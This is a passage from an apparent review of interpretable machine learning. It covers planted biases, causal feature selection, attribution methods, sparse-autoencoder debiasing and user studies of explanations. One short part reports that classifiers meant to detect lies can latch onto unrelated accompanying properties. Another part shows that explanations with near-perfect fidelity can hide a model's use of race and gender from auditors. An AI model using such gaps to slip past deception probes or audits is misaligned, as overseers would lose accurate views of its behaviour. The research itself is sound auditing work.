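| Symbolic regression | 0.75 | 0.14 | 42.4 | 0.34 |
| Linear regression | 0.74 | 9.50 | 41.5 | 6.19 |
| XGBoost | 3.43 | 3.55 | 11.5 | 0.74 |
| Random forest | 7.81 | 7.64 | 8.66 | 0.68 |
| Neural network | 2.01 | 12.6 | 42.3 | 0.60 |

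Neither the graph-based nor the all-feature versions were consistently better on ordinary test data, but every graph-based model beat every all-feature model under the intervention. The graph-based symbolic regression also recovered nearly all the terms in the true equations.

The all-feature symbolic formula omits batch size, so its error of 42.4% is the error of a model that does not respond to the intervention at all. The all-feature linear regression and neural network had almost the same error, so they probably responded very little to batch size. The GAM and the tree-based models responded more, but still too little or in the wrong way.

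This failure was avoidable. The full list of features includes both direct causes of energy use, and adding the number of workers would not improve a perfect model that used those two. But the GAMs could not represent interactions, and a linear model can't represent curves, so the number of workers may have helped them approximate the true equation. The renewal model's reliance on ad spending was similar, because the confounders were available there too.

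The paper states that all the models did worse under the intervention than on the test data, but its figures show that four of the six graph-based models did better. These four may have done better because do(size = 300) tests a model at only one batch size, so errors for very large or very small batches don't count.

The experiment does not show how much of the gap between the two versions comes from the choice of features. The graph-based models also got updated inputs, because they recalculated everything that batch size affects, whereas the all-feature models got only the new batch size. Separating these two influences requires two more tests of the GAM:

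| Features used to predict energy | Other inputs left at old values | Other inputs updated |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 10.2% | Not tested |
| Direct causes only | Not tested | 0.41% |

If the all-feature GAM did well with updated inputs, the missing updates would explain most of its error. It seems likely to do well, because the updated batches would have the usual number of workers for their size, as in the training data. Even the symbolic formula could respond correctly to a larger batch through the number of workers. If the GAM with only direct causes did well with old inputs, that would show that choosing the right features can be enough without updating the inputs. The updated values should come from the true equations, so that errors in the models for workers and productivity don't affect the comparison.

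Another useful test would change the number of workers directly. The true change in energy use is zero, and the graph-based models would predict zero because workers are not among their inputs for energy. The all-feature GAM would predict whatever change its workers curve shows. This would test the manager's mistake more directly than do(size = 300) does.

Zapata Gonzalez also supplied the true causal graph, and he acknowledges that he did not test what happens when the graph is wrong. A factory would have to draw its own graph. If it left out the arrow from batch size to energy use, its graph-based model could not respond correctly to a larger batch either.

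He repeated the comparison on four synthetic benchmark datasets with four or nine variables, again using the true graphs. The median error of the all-feature GAM was 24.3% on test data and 112.3% under interventions, compared with 25.0% and 104.7% for the graph-based GAM. The graph-based version again did better under interventions for all six kinds of model, but by only 6 to 9 percentage points. Predicting zero every time gives an error of 100% on this measure, so none of the models was much use for deciding what to do.

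### A competition with manipulated test sets

Guyon, Aliferis and colleagues (2008), in *Design and Analysis of the Causation and Prediction Challenge*, describe a competition on prediction under intervention. It had four tasks from different fields, each with a yes-or-no outcome. The training data and one test set came from a "natural" distribution, in which nobody had interfered with the features. In the two other test sets, an outside agent had manipulated some of the features. The organisers withheld the test outcomes, and entrants submitted their predictions and a list of the features they had used.

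Causal knowledge becomes useful for prediction when someone manipulates the features. Coughing helps to predict lung cancer in natural data, but if everyone takes cough medicine, the absence of a cough no longer indicates healthy lungs. If an experimenter sets every feature except the outcome at random, only the outcome's direct causes remain predictive, because random assignment removes every causal influence on the features. *LUCAS and LUCAP*, a guide to the competition, illustrates this with a toy example and introduces probes, which are planted artificial features whose relation to the outcome the organisers know.

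The competition scored predictions and feature lists separately. For an unordered list, the feature score measured how accurately the listed features identified members of the outcome's Markov boundary. For a ranked list, it measured how well the ranking separated members of the boundary from other features. The guide warns that the prediction and feature scores might not be correlated, and only the prediction score decided the winner, so an entrant could do well without finding the causes.

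Chang and Lin (2008) report that linear classifiers with simple feature rankings were effective on the competition's data. One ranking measured how much accuracy fell without each feature, which involves no causal reasoning. Good predictions after a change do not necessarily require causal feature selection, as Nastl and Hardt's results on real datasets also show. How much causal knowledge helps depends on which features the agent manipulates and how much the model relied on them.

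### The missing experiment on feature choice

None of these experiments varies only the list of features that a practitioner chooses. Cawley (2008), in *Causal & Non-Causal Feature Selection for Ridge Regression*, comes close by comparing causal and non-causal selection methods for linear classifiers when the relations between features and outcome may differ between training and use. But there, algorithms select the features. Nastl and Hardt compared feature lists that people had sorted by hand, but without planted biases or known effects.

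In the missing experiment, the experimenter would give several practitioners the same simulated records and column descriptions, and ask each for a list of inputs. The experimenter would then fit the same GAM with each practitioner's list, with all the features, with only the plausible causes, and with the correct adjustment set for each effect. Because the data are simulated, the experimenter could measure how far each curve was from the true effect and how much each model relied on the planted feature. Some versions should include a second column that carries the same bias, to test whether people who remove the obvious column leave its proxy in the model.

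Without such a study, we can calculate what a given choice of inputs does, but not how often practitioners make choices that cause serious errors.

### Planted cues in images

Experiments with images show what happens when a model's weights can't be interpreted directly. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In a balanced version, half the cats and half the dogs had the watermark, and in a third version, none did. The table shows average accuracy, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

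| Watermarks in the training data | Tested with 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested with half of each | Tested with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Half of each | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| None | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the top row relied on the watermark. They lost 13 points when it became uninformative but only 6 when it disappeared. The inspection codes show the same pattern, since shuffling them does more harm than blanking them.

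The researchers then used five attribution methods to measure how much importance the watermarked area received relative to the rest of the image. The area received about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this score, depending on the method. When they compared networks trained on data where the watermark was informative with networks trained on the balanced data, the difference in training explained at most 3% of the variation.

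The attribution maps gave the watermark even more importance in networks that had never seen one during training. Most of the maps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network. A highlighted watermark therefore doesn't show that the network treats it as a sign of a dog. This weakens the evidence from a well-known earlier case, in which an attribution map highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses, although that network may well have relied on the watermark.

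The attributions were partly right about the models. The networks trained without watermarks lost about 3 points when half the test images had one, so the watermark disturbed their predictions. As in the suppressor benchmarks, an importance score doesn't show whether a feature is a clue or a disturbance. A better test is to run a network on the same photograph with and without the watermark. If the watermark is a clue, adding it should push predictions towards "dog" on average.

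#### Equal correlations, unequal reliance

Two equally strong planted correlations can affect a network very differently. In *SpurBreast* (2025), Won, De Neve and colleagues selected breast scans so that a chosen attribute matched the diagnosis perfectly in the training and validation data. In one version, all the images with tumours came from one ethnic group and all those without came from another. They tested two kinds of network on randomly selected patients, among whom the planted correlation did not hold.

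| Planted attribute | Accuracy on validation data | Accuracy on unbiased test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71–79% | 77–82% |
| Ethnicity | 81–85% | 71–72% |
| Menopause status | 71–85% | 69–71% |
| Type of surgery | 70–75% | 74–77% |
| Strength of the scanner's magnet | 99% | 52–55% |
| Image upright or upside down | 100% | 52% |

Ethnicity, menopause status and surgery predicted the label as well as the scanner did, but a network has to infer them from the image, which seems to be hard. The networks detected magnet strength easily, although people can't tell the two types of scan apart by eye. The ethnicity networks also had only 4,974 training images, against 9,562 for magnet strength, so the smaller dataset may partly explain their lower test accuracy.

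The networks relied modestly on ethnicity, but a model trained on tabular data would rely on it more. If ethnicity has its own column and perfectly matches the outcome in the training data, a linear model or a GAM can use it immediately.

#### Reversing the correlation

Reversing a correlation between training and testing helps distinguish the features a model uses from those that merely accompany its predictions. Janizek, Lateef and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, using simple synthetic images that varied in properties such as colour and shape. They fine-tuned OpenFlamingo-4B, a model that takes images and text as input, to predict a yes-or-no label. One property had a reliable positive correlation with the label in both the training and test images. Another, spurious property had a correlation of −0.8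 with the label in the training images and a positive correlation in the test images.

In a model trained this way, the spurious property should count against the label. An auditor who looks only at correlations in the test images may conclude the opposite. Suppose the output is A − 0.5B, where A is the reliable property, B is the spurious one, and both have variance 1. If their correlation in the test images is 0.8, the covariance of B with the output is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The output therefore tends to be higher when B is higher, even though raising B while holding A fixed lowers it.

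Janizek and colleagues propose a method that finds the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a property, then calculates how a small step in that direction changes the output. In 60 trials, this method got the sign of the spurious property's effect right 92% of the time. A method based only on correlations was right 18% of the time, which is worse than guessing because the experiment was designed to mislead it. For the reliable property, both methods were right at least 98% of the time, so they would have looked equally good in a test without a reversal.

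They also fine-tuned models at five different correlation strengths and compared the method's scores with the measured effect of changing each property. The overall correlation was 0.53. The method worked well for six of the eight pairs of properties but failed for the two that concerned position in the image. The 92% figure covers only the six pairs that worked, and it measures whether the scores had the right sign, not whether they had the right size.

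A GAM's shape curve would pass this reversal test, because it shows how the prediction changes when one input changes. M-plots could fail it, because they average the predictions over all cases that share a value of that input. But passing shows only that a method describes the model correctly, since the spurious property has no causal effect on the label in either direction.

### Biased classifiers built on language models

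In text, a bias can be spread over many words. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

The classifiers used the internal activity of two language models, the small Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B. To make this activity readable, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break it down into many units that are each active for only a few kinds of text. Their procedure, SHIFT, has four steps:

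1. Find the units that contribute most to the classifier's predictions.
2. Have a person read examples of text that activate each unit and judge whether the unit is relevant to the task.
3. Switch off the irrelevant units.
4. Optionally, retrain the final layer of the classifier on the same biased data.

The search found 67 units for Pythia and 46 for Gemma. The researchers judged 55 of the Pythia units and 43 of the Gemma units irrelevant, in some cases because they promoted words associated with women. In the table, "agreement with gender" is how often the classifier labels a man as a professor or a woman as a nurse. It would be 50% if gender made no difference.

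| Classifier | Correct profession (Pythia / Gemma) | Agreement with gender (Pythia / Gemma) | Accuracy for the worst group (Pythia / Gemma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biased data | 62% / 68% | 87% / 82% | 24% / 18% |
| Random units switched off | 62% / 67% | 88% / 82% | 24% / 18% |
| SHIFT | 89% / 76% | 54% / 52% | 76% / 50% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93% / 95% | 52% / 52% | 89% / 93% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93% / 95% | 49% / 51% | 92% / 93% |

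With retraining, SHIFT did almost as well as training on balanced data, even though every example it used had the planted bias. Retraining brought the bias back in the salary simulation but not here, probably because SHIFT had removed most of the accessible information about gender.

Critics object that the task is too easy to show that SHIFT is useful. Gender appears in individual words such as "she" and "Mr", so a simpler method might work as well. Researchers repeated the Pythia experiment after deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies, and trained an ordinary classifier on what was left. It identified 93.7% of professions correctly overall and 89.2% in the worst group, as good as SHIFT with retraining. This classifier used an early layer of the model, and overall accuracy was 86.5% with the layer that Marks and colleagues used.

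The critics also tried switching off only the ten irrelevant units closest to the input words. This gave 85.6% accuracy without retraining, close to the 88.5% from switching off all 55. They conclude that this dataset can't show SHIFT's advantage over deleting words, not that SHIFT is a bad method. A harder test would use a bias that no short list of words could capture.

Deleting words requires knowing that gender is the problem, and SHIFT is meant for cases where nobody knows. But Marks and colleagues planted the gender bias themselves before judging the units. Their results show that a person can remove a suspected bias by reading units. They don't show how well someone without that suspicion would do. The word-deletion test is also a small version of the missing experiment on feature choice, because it changes the inputs and keeps the planted bias fixed.

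#### Which of two cues a classifier learns

When two cues predict the training label equally well, the data don't determine which one a classifier will learn. A 2026 experiment on "feature strength" studied this with 37 properties of text, such as language, tone and whether the text contains lies. In one pairing, every Spanish passage was computer code and every English passage was prose. The trained classifier then labeled Spanish prose and English code by language rather than by whether the text was code.

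The researchers ran 1,326 such contests and gave each property a strength score, like a chess rating. The difference between two scores predicts the log-odds that the classifier will follow one property over the other. If language scored 4 and code scored 1, for example, the classifier would be predicted to follow language about 95% of the time. For pairs left out when calculating the scores, the scores predicted the winner 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned language models and 96.5% for probes, linear classifiers trained on a model's internal activity.

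Language and unusual spelling were among the strongest properties, while lying, flattery and harmful advice were among the weakest. A classifier meant to detect lies could therefore learn to detect almost any other property that accompanies lies in its training data. Naming the intended property in the prompt usually helped fine-tuned models but hardly affected the probes.

These scores depend on the experimental setup. The scores for probes and for fine-tuned models were only weakly correlated. In some cases, the property the model learned also depended on which values the researchers paired. When confident texts were happy and hedged texts were sad, the model learned mood, but with the pairing reversed, it learned confidence. The findings need independent confirmation because AI tools carried out most of the work, and the researcher in charge thought it more likely than not that at least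 one conclusion was wrong, though probably not the overall picture.

For probes, a property's strength depended largely on how much it changed the average internal activity. The scale of a named feature can have a similar effect. Suppose two columns contain the same information, but the numbers in one are twice as large. If training picks the weights with the smallest sum of squares, as in Khani and Liang's example, the column with larger numbers supplies 80% of the prediction. Putting both columns on the same scale removes this advantage, but the data still can't show which column matters.

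### What planted biases cannot show about unknown ones

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which correlation to break. A hospital looking for an unknown bias doesn't know which column to shuffle or which patients' data to collect for an unbiased test. Its validation data usually contain the same bias as its training data, as in the breast scans, where networks with 99% validation accuracy did little better than guessing on the unbiased test.

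In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested correction methods under more realistic conditions by leaving the planted correlation in the validation data and keeping the datasets small. Most methods needed labels showing which images contain the planted cue. An automated tool for finding those images performed poorly when the cue was complex or when few images broke the correlation. Having few images that broke the correlation also made choosing between models unreliable. If a validation set contains only ten such images, for example, a model that gets seven right may be no better than one that gets five.

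A high detection rate for planted biases may not hold for unknown ones. Suppose experimenters plant ten biases in a hospital's data, and an audit finds eight of them along with four real ones. If real biases are as easy to find as planted ones, the audit found about 80% of them too, so there are about five and one is still hidden. If the audit is only half as likely to find a real bias as a planted one, there are about ten, and six are still hidden. The experiment doesn't show which assumption is right, but planted biases are probably easier to find on average, because researchers can plant only biases they have thought of.

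Real biases are also usually mixed with relevant information. Removing a watermark loses no information about whether an animal is a dog, but removing everything connected with asthma from a model of pneumonia survival would also remove information that doctors need. An experiment with watermarks does not test whether a method can separate the misleading part of a feature's effect from the rest.

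A simulation may also favour methods that suit its equations. In research on gene networks, methods that do well on synthetic data often do badly on real data. In a 2024 competition with 47,000 synthetic datasets, algorithms trained on labelled examples recognised confounders, mediators and colliders much better than traditional methods did. These algorithms may have learned patterns specific to how the organisers generated the data, so their success doesn't show that they could find a confounder in hospital records.

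An auditing method's failures on planted biases are more informative than its successes. If the method misses an obvious planted bias, or highlights a watermark just as strongly when the watermark did not predict the label in training, there is little reason to trust it with a subtler bias. A success shows that the method can find that kind of bias at that strength. Tests with weaker correlations, duplicated columns and partly causal features can show where it stops working.

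## Whether people notice a planted bias or read a model causally

An interpretable model helps to expose a bias only if someone reads it and recognises the problem. Rudin was confident that people would have noticed the X-ray network's reliance on the word "portable" if they could have read the model. Researchers have tested how well readers notice such problems, and whether they infer causes from statements about a model. Some experiments used interpretable models, while others used explanations of black boxes, which can mislead people about the model as well as the world.

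### Data scientists and planted flaws

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted flaws in the Adult census data and gave it to 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Six worked with an EBM and five with SHAP plots of boosted trees. Everyone got a printed tutorial and time to explore, then answered questions designed to bring out each flaw.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed |
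|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Changed age to 38, the average, for 10% of people earning more than $50,000 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education under two names | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary groups | Sorted weekly working hours into four broad ranges | 3 of 11 |
| Old data | Asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
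| Too few cases | Asked how to improve the model from explanations of 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

Most participants recognised the last two problems, but the questions about those problems hinted at the difficulty. Participants noticed the four flaws hidden in the data in 11 of 44 possible cases, even though any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish for more testing counted as noticing.

Only the change to age is a planted bias in the sense used here. Such a bias can be strong. Suppose that of every 1,000 people, 240 earn more than $50,000 and 25 are 38 years old, eight of them high earners. Changing the age of a tenth of all high earners to 38 adds about 23 high earners at that age, which raises the share of 38-year-olds who are high earners from 32% to about 65%. In the experiment, the model's predictions had a spike at 38. One participant who saw it in the EBM wrote, "Not sure why, but the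 explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another compared averages in the data, found that they agreed with the SHAP plot, and was satisfied. But the averages came from the same altered records, so the comparison could only confirm that the model had learned what was in them.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw the real plots. The rest saw feature-importance charts with the names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. People who saw the rearranged charts had less confidence in the model, and those using the EBM were more sceptical than those using SHAP. EBM users also answered more factual questions about the plots correctly. This gives some support to interpretable models, but the two tools displayed different models, so the comparison isn't only between ways of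 presenting the same model.

The rearranged charts did not make people significantly less willing to deploy the model. Across the whole survey, 18% thought the model was not ready, 14% were neutral, and the rest, about two-thirds, thought it was ready. Some participants made up reasons for what they saw. One, looking at a rearranged chart, said it made sense that a married, white, college-educated person would have a high income. Another, looking at real plots, explained that widowed people earn more because they are more likely to inherit. Both explanations sound plausible, even though the first was based on a rearranged chart, so plausibility is a poor test of a model.

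Only 1.9% of participants could accurately describe the vertical axis of a shape curve or the equivalent SHAP plot, and 48% did not understand it at all. People with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

### Catching a mistake in a visible model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. The model used either two features, bathrooms and floor area, or eight. Some participants saw its weights, while for others it was a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between the groups' answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

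In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights made the most accurate guesses. But they did not follow the model's predictions more closely than people who had the eight-feature black box, although following the model would on average have improved their estimates.

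The researchers also included apartments that the model would overprice. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one. People who could see the weights were often worse at spotting the overpricing than people who couldn't, though seeing the weights might be expected to help.

| Experiment | Participants | Main change | Correcting the price of an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms |
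|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse when the weights were visible |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Worse when the weights were visible |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before meeting the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a message about the unusual layout | Worse without the message, no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment. Their fourth experiment supports this, because a message pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms improved estimates and largely removed the disadvantage of seeing the weights. In the first two experiments, people may also have stayed close to the guess they had just made of the model's prediction. People who could see the weights guessed that prediction more accurately, so when the model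 overpriced an apartment, they started from a figure that was too high.

The researchers saw from the visible weights that the model would overvalue bathrooms and designed the unusual apartments accordingly, which would have been harder with a black box. Transparency therefore helped experts looking for faults in the whole model, but not lay people pricing one apartment at a time. Rudin's prediction is more plausible for the first task than for the second.

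None of the four experiments included a causal question. A participant who could predict the model's output perfectly might still have believed that installing a bathroom adds $350,000 to an apartment's value, which the weight alone doesn't justify.

### Objectionable features and their proxies

People notice a feature they find objectionable if it is named in the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students which of 37 features a model should use to advise judges on bail. Most students wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

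The researchers then built a classifier that did the opposite, using race and gender but neither of the preferred features. The classifier was a set of readable if-then rules. They also built three other sets of rules to explain it, each of which agreed with the classifier in 97% to 99% of test cases. They showed each of 41 students either the classifier's own rules or, in most cases, one of the explanations, and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

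| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

With about ten students in each group, the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance, but the difference between these two groups and the other two is much too large for that. The students' written reasons also show that their trust depended mainly on whether race and gender appeared.

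Because features are correlated, an explanation can closely match a classifier's predictions without using the same features. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with an extreme case in which two features are always equal. A classifier that uses the prohibited feature and an explanation that uses the permitted one then always agree, so comparing their predictions cannot reveal the substitution.

Part of this experiment on black-box explanations also applies to interpretable models. The third explanation is a readable model that makes the same decision as the objectionable classifier for 98.2% of defendants. If a court used it as the actual model, the rules shown would be the ones that decided each case, but nearly every defendant would get the same decision as before. The remaining 1.8% could still matter, particularly if most of them belong to one group. A selection method that drops race and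 keeps correlated features could produce such a model without anyone intending to deceive.

Goyal, Nguyen and Baumler (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that explanations helped people detect bias when the model used the protected feature itself, but not when the bias came through a proxy. In both cases, explanations tended to make people agree more with the model's biased decisions. Telling people about the model's bias, or about the correlation between the proxy and the protected feature, helped when the bias came through a proxy, but a list of weights contains neither piece of information.

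Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) found in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* that more detail can also distract readers from the feature that matters. They told participants that an AI system predicted who would pass the American bar exam, which is required to practise law. In fact, the system's only rule was that Black men fail and everyone else passes. This rule was 93.7% accurate, while predicting that everyone passes would have been 94.8% accurate.

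Each of 83 participants judged eight candidates. One group saw only the candidates' profiles and the model's predictions. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidates' scores and profiles of similar candidates. The extra information was true but did not reveal the rule. The group with the most information agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% in the other groups, and trusted it more than the group with the least. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either of the others, but nobody in any group worked out the rule.

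The researchers chose the details to hide the discrimination. For example, they showed whether similar candidates had actually passed rather than what the model predicted for them. The experiment therefore shows that accurate information can mislead people, but not how often ordinary explanations do so. The effects on ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics were not statistically significant. Showing people the actual rule would probably have exposed the problem at once, as it did for nearly all the law students who saw the bail classifier.

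### From a model's prediction to causal advice

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested whether an explanation of a prediction changes what people believe about causes. They asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wants a higher salary. The nine features included an advanced degree, an office plant and a penthouse apartment. A control group heard nothing about AI. Another group learned that an AI system had used these features to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group also read a counterfactual explanation for each feature, for example, that if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000.

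For each feature, participants rated whether people who have it also tend to earn more, which is a claim about the population. They then rated how strongly they would recommend that Tom acquire it to earn more. That rating depends on what they believe the intervention would do.

The explanations significantly raised the recommendations, compared with both the control group and the group that saw only the prediction. They made no significant difference for the degree or for working in the public or private sector, where recommendations were already high. Both groups that heard about the AI system differed from the control group in their ratings of whether the features go with higher pay, but people who also read the explanations did not give significantly different ratings from people who saw only the prediction. The explanations therefore seem to have led people to infer what Tom should do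 from a statement about the model, without making the features look like better predictors.

The effect was fairly small, and a recommendation is an indirect measure of causal belief, because someone may suggest buying a plant while doubting that it will help. People who saw the explanations also learned something they couldn't learn from the prediction alone, that changing this one feature would be enough to change the model's answer. Some of the effect may come from that information rather than from the counterfactual wording. The first experiment had only about 30 people in each group, but a second one with 271 participants found the same pattern.

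### Warnings and corrections

The second experiment also tested a correction. Half the participants read a note explaining that a feature correlated with salary need not cause it. In the two groups that heard about the AI system, the note also said that AI systems learn correlations. For people who saw counterfactual explanations, it added that these too were about correlations. With the note, this group's recommendations fell to about the level of those from people who had seen only the prediction. Participants read the note at the start and again before answering the questions, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts or whether a single sentence in a manual would work as well.

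Lakkaraju and Bastani also warned the students that the explanations were correlational, not causal, and most of those who saw explanations without race and gender still trusted the model. Because every student got the warning, the study can't show whether it affected their trust. The students were also deciding whether to deploy a model, not whether changing a feature would change a defendant's behaviour.

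Giving people more explanations may not correct a misreading. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a neural network that decided on applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants usually understood what an explanation showed. When they needed something it did not show, they often assumed something about how the explanation worked and inferred an answer from that. Access to other explanations through a dashboard or chatbot did not reliably correct these misreadings.

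Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that first tells people why an explanation can't answer their question, and then offers one that can. In an online study with 316 participants, the chatbot significantly improved people's ability to recognise unsupported conclusions. Like the message about unusual apartments, it gives people a specific warning while they are making the judgement. For a shape curve, the equivalent might be a line beneath the plot naming the features the model holds fixed and any known confounders it lacks.

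### What carries over to interpretable models

The results of Tešić and Hahn probably apply to interpretable models too. Their AI system was fictional, and participants never learned what kind of model it was. Anyone could derive the same counterfactual explanation for Tom from a GAM by using its curves to find which change would raise the prediction above £30,000. The explanation would correctly describe the GAM, but it still wouldn't give Tom a reason to buy a plant.

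Some of the misreadings that Xuan and colleagues found could also occur with shape curves. One explanation they used was an individual conditional expectation curve, which shows how the prediction for one person changes as one feature varies. In a GAM without terms for pairs of features, this is the shape curve moved up or down. Participants treated characteristics of these curves as evidence of the feature's importance. But a feature with a steep curve may matter little to the predictions if nearly everyone has the same value of it.

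Interpretable models prevent the common mistake of reading a feature's attribution as the amount the prediction would change if the feature rose by one unit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that published papers have made this claim. Suppose a linear model gives batch size a weight of 2, and a batch is three units larger than average. SHAP, ignoring correlations, attributes 2 × 3 = 6 units of the prediction to batch size, but one more unit of size would add only 2. A reader who can see the weight knows the correct change is 2. The same paper also lists claims that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon, but seeing the weights does not justify those claims.

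A completely correct explanation can still confuse many readers. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 200 people used feature attributions to predict the decisions of a simulated AI that classified time series. Even when the attributions were fully correct, only some participants scored well above chance. Some predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Time series are probably harder to read than a model with two weights, but the result is still a reason not to treat successful prediction as proof of understanding.

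None of these experiments showed people a GAM trained on data with a known confounder and then asked what an intervention would do. The simulated factory would suit such a test. Participants would see the upward curve for workers and estimate how much energy use would change if the manager added ten people to every batch without changing its size, where the correct answer is zero. Comparing their answers with and without a note about batch size would show how many people read the curve causally and whether naming the confounder stops them.
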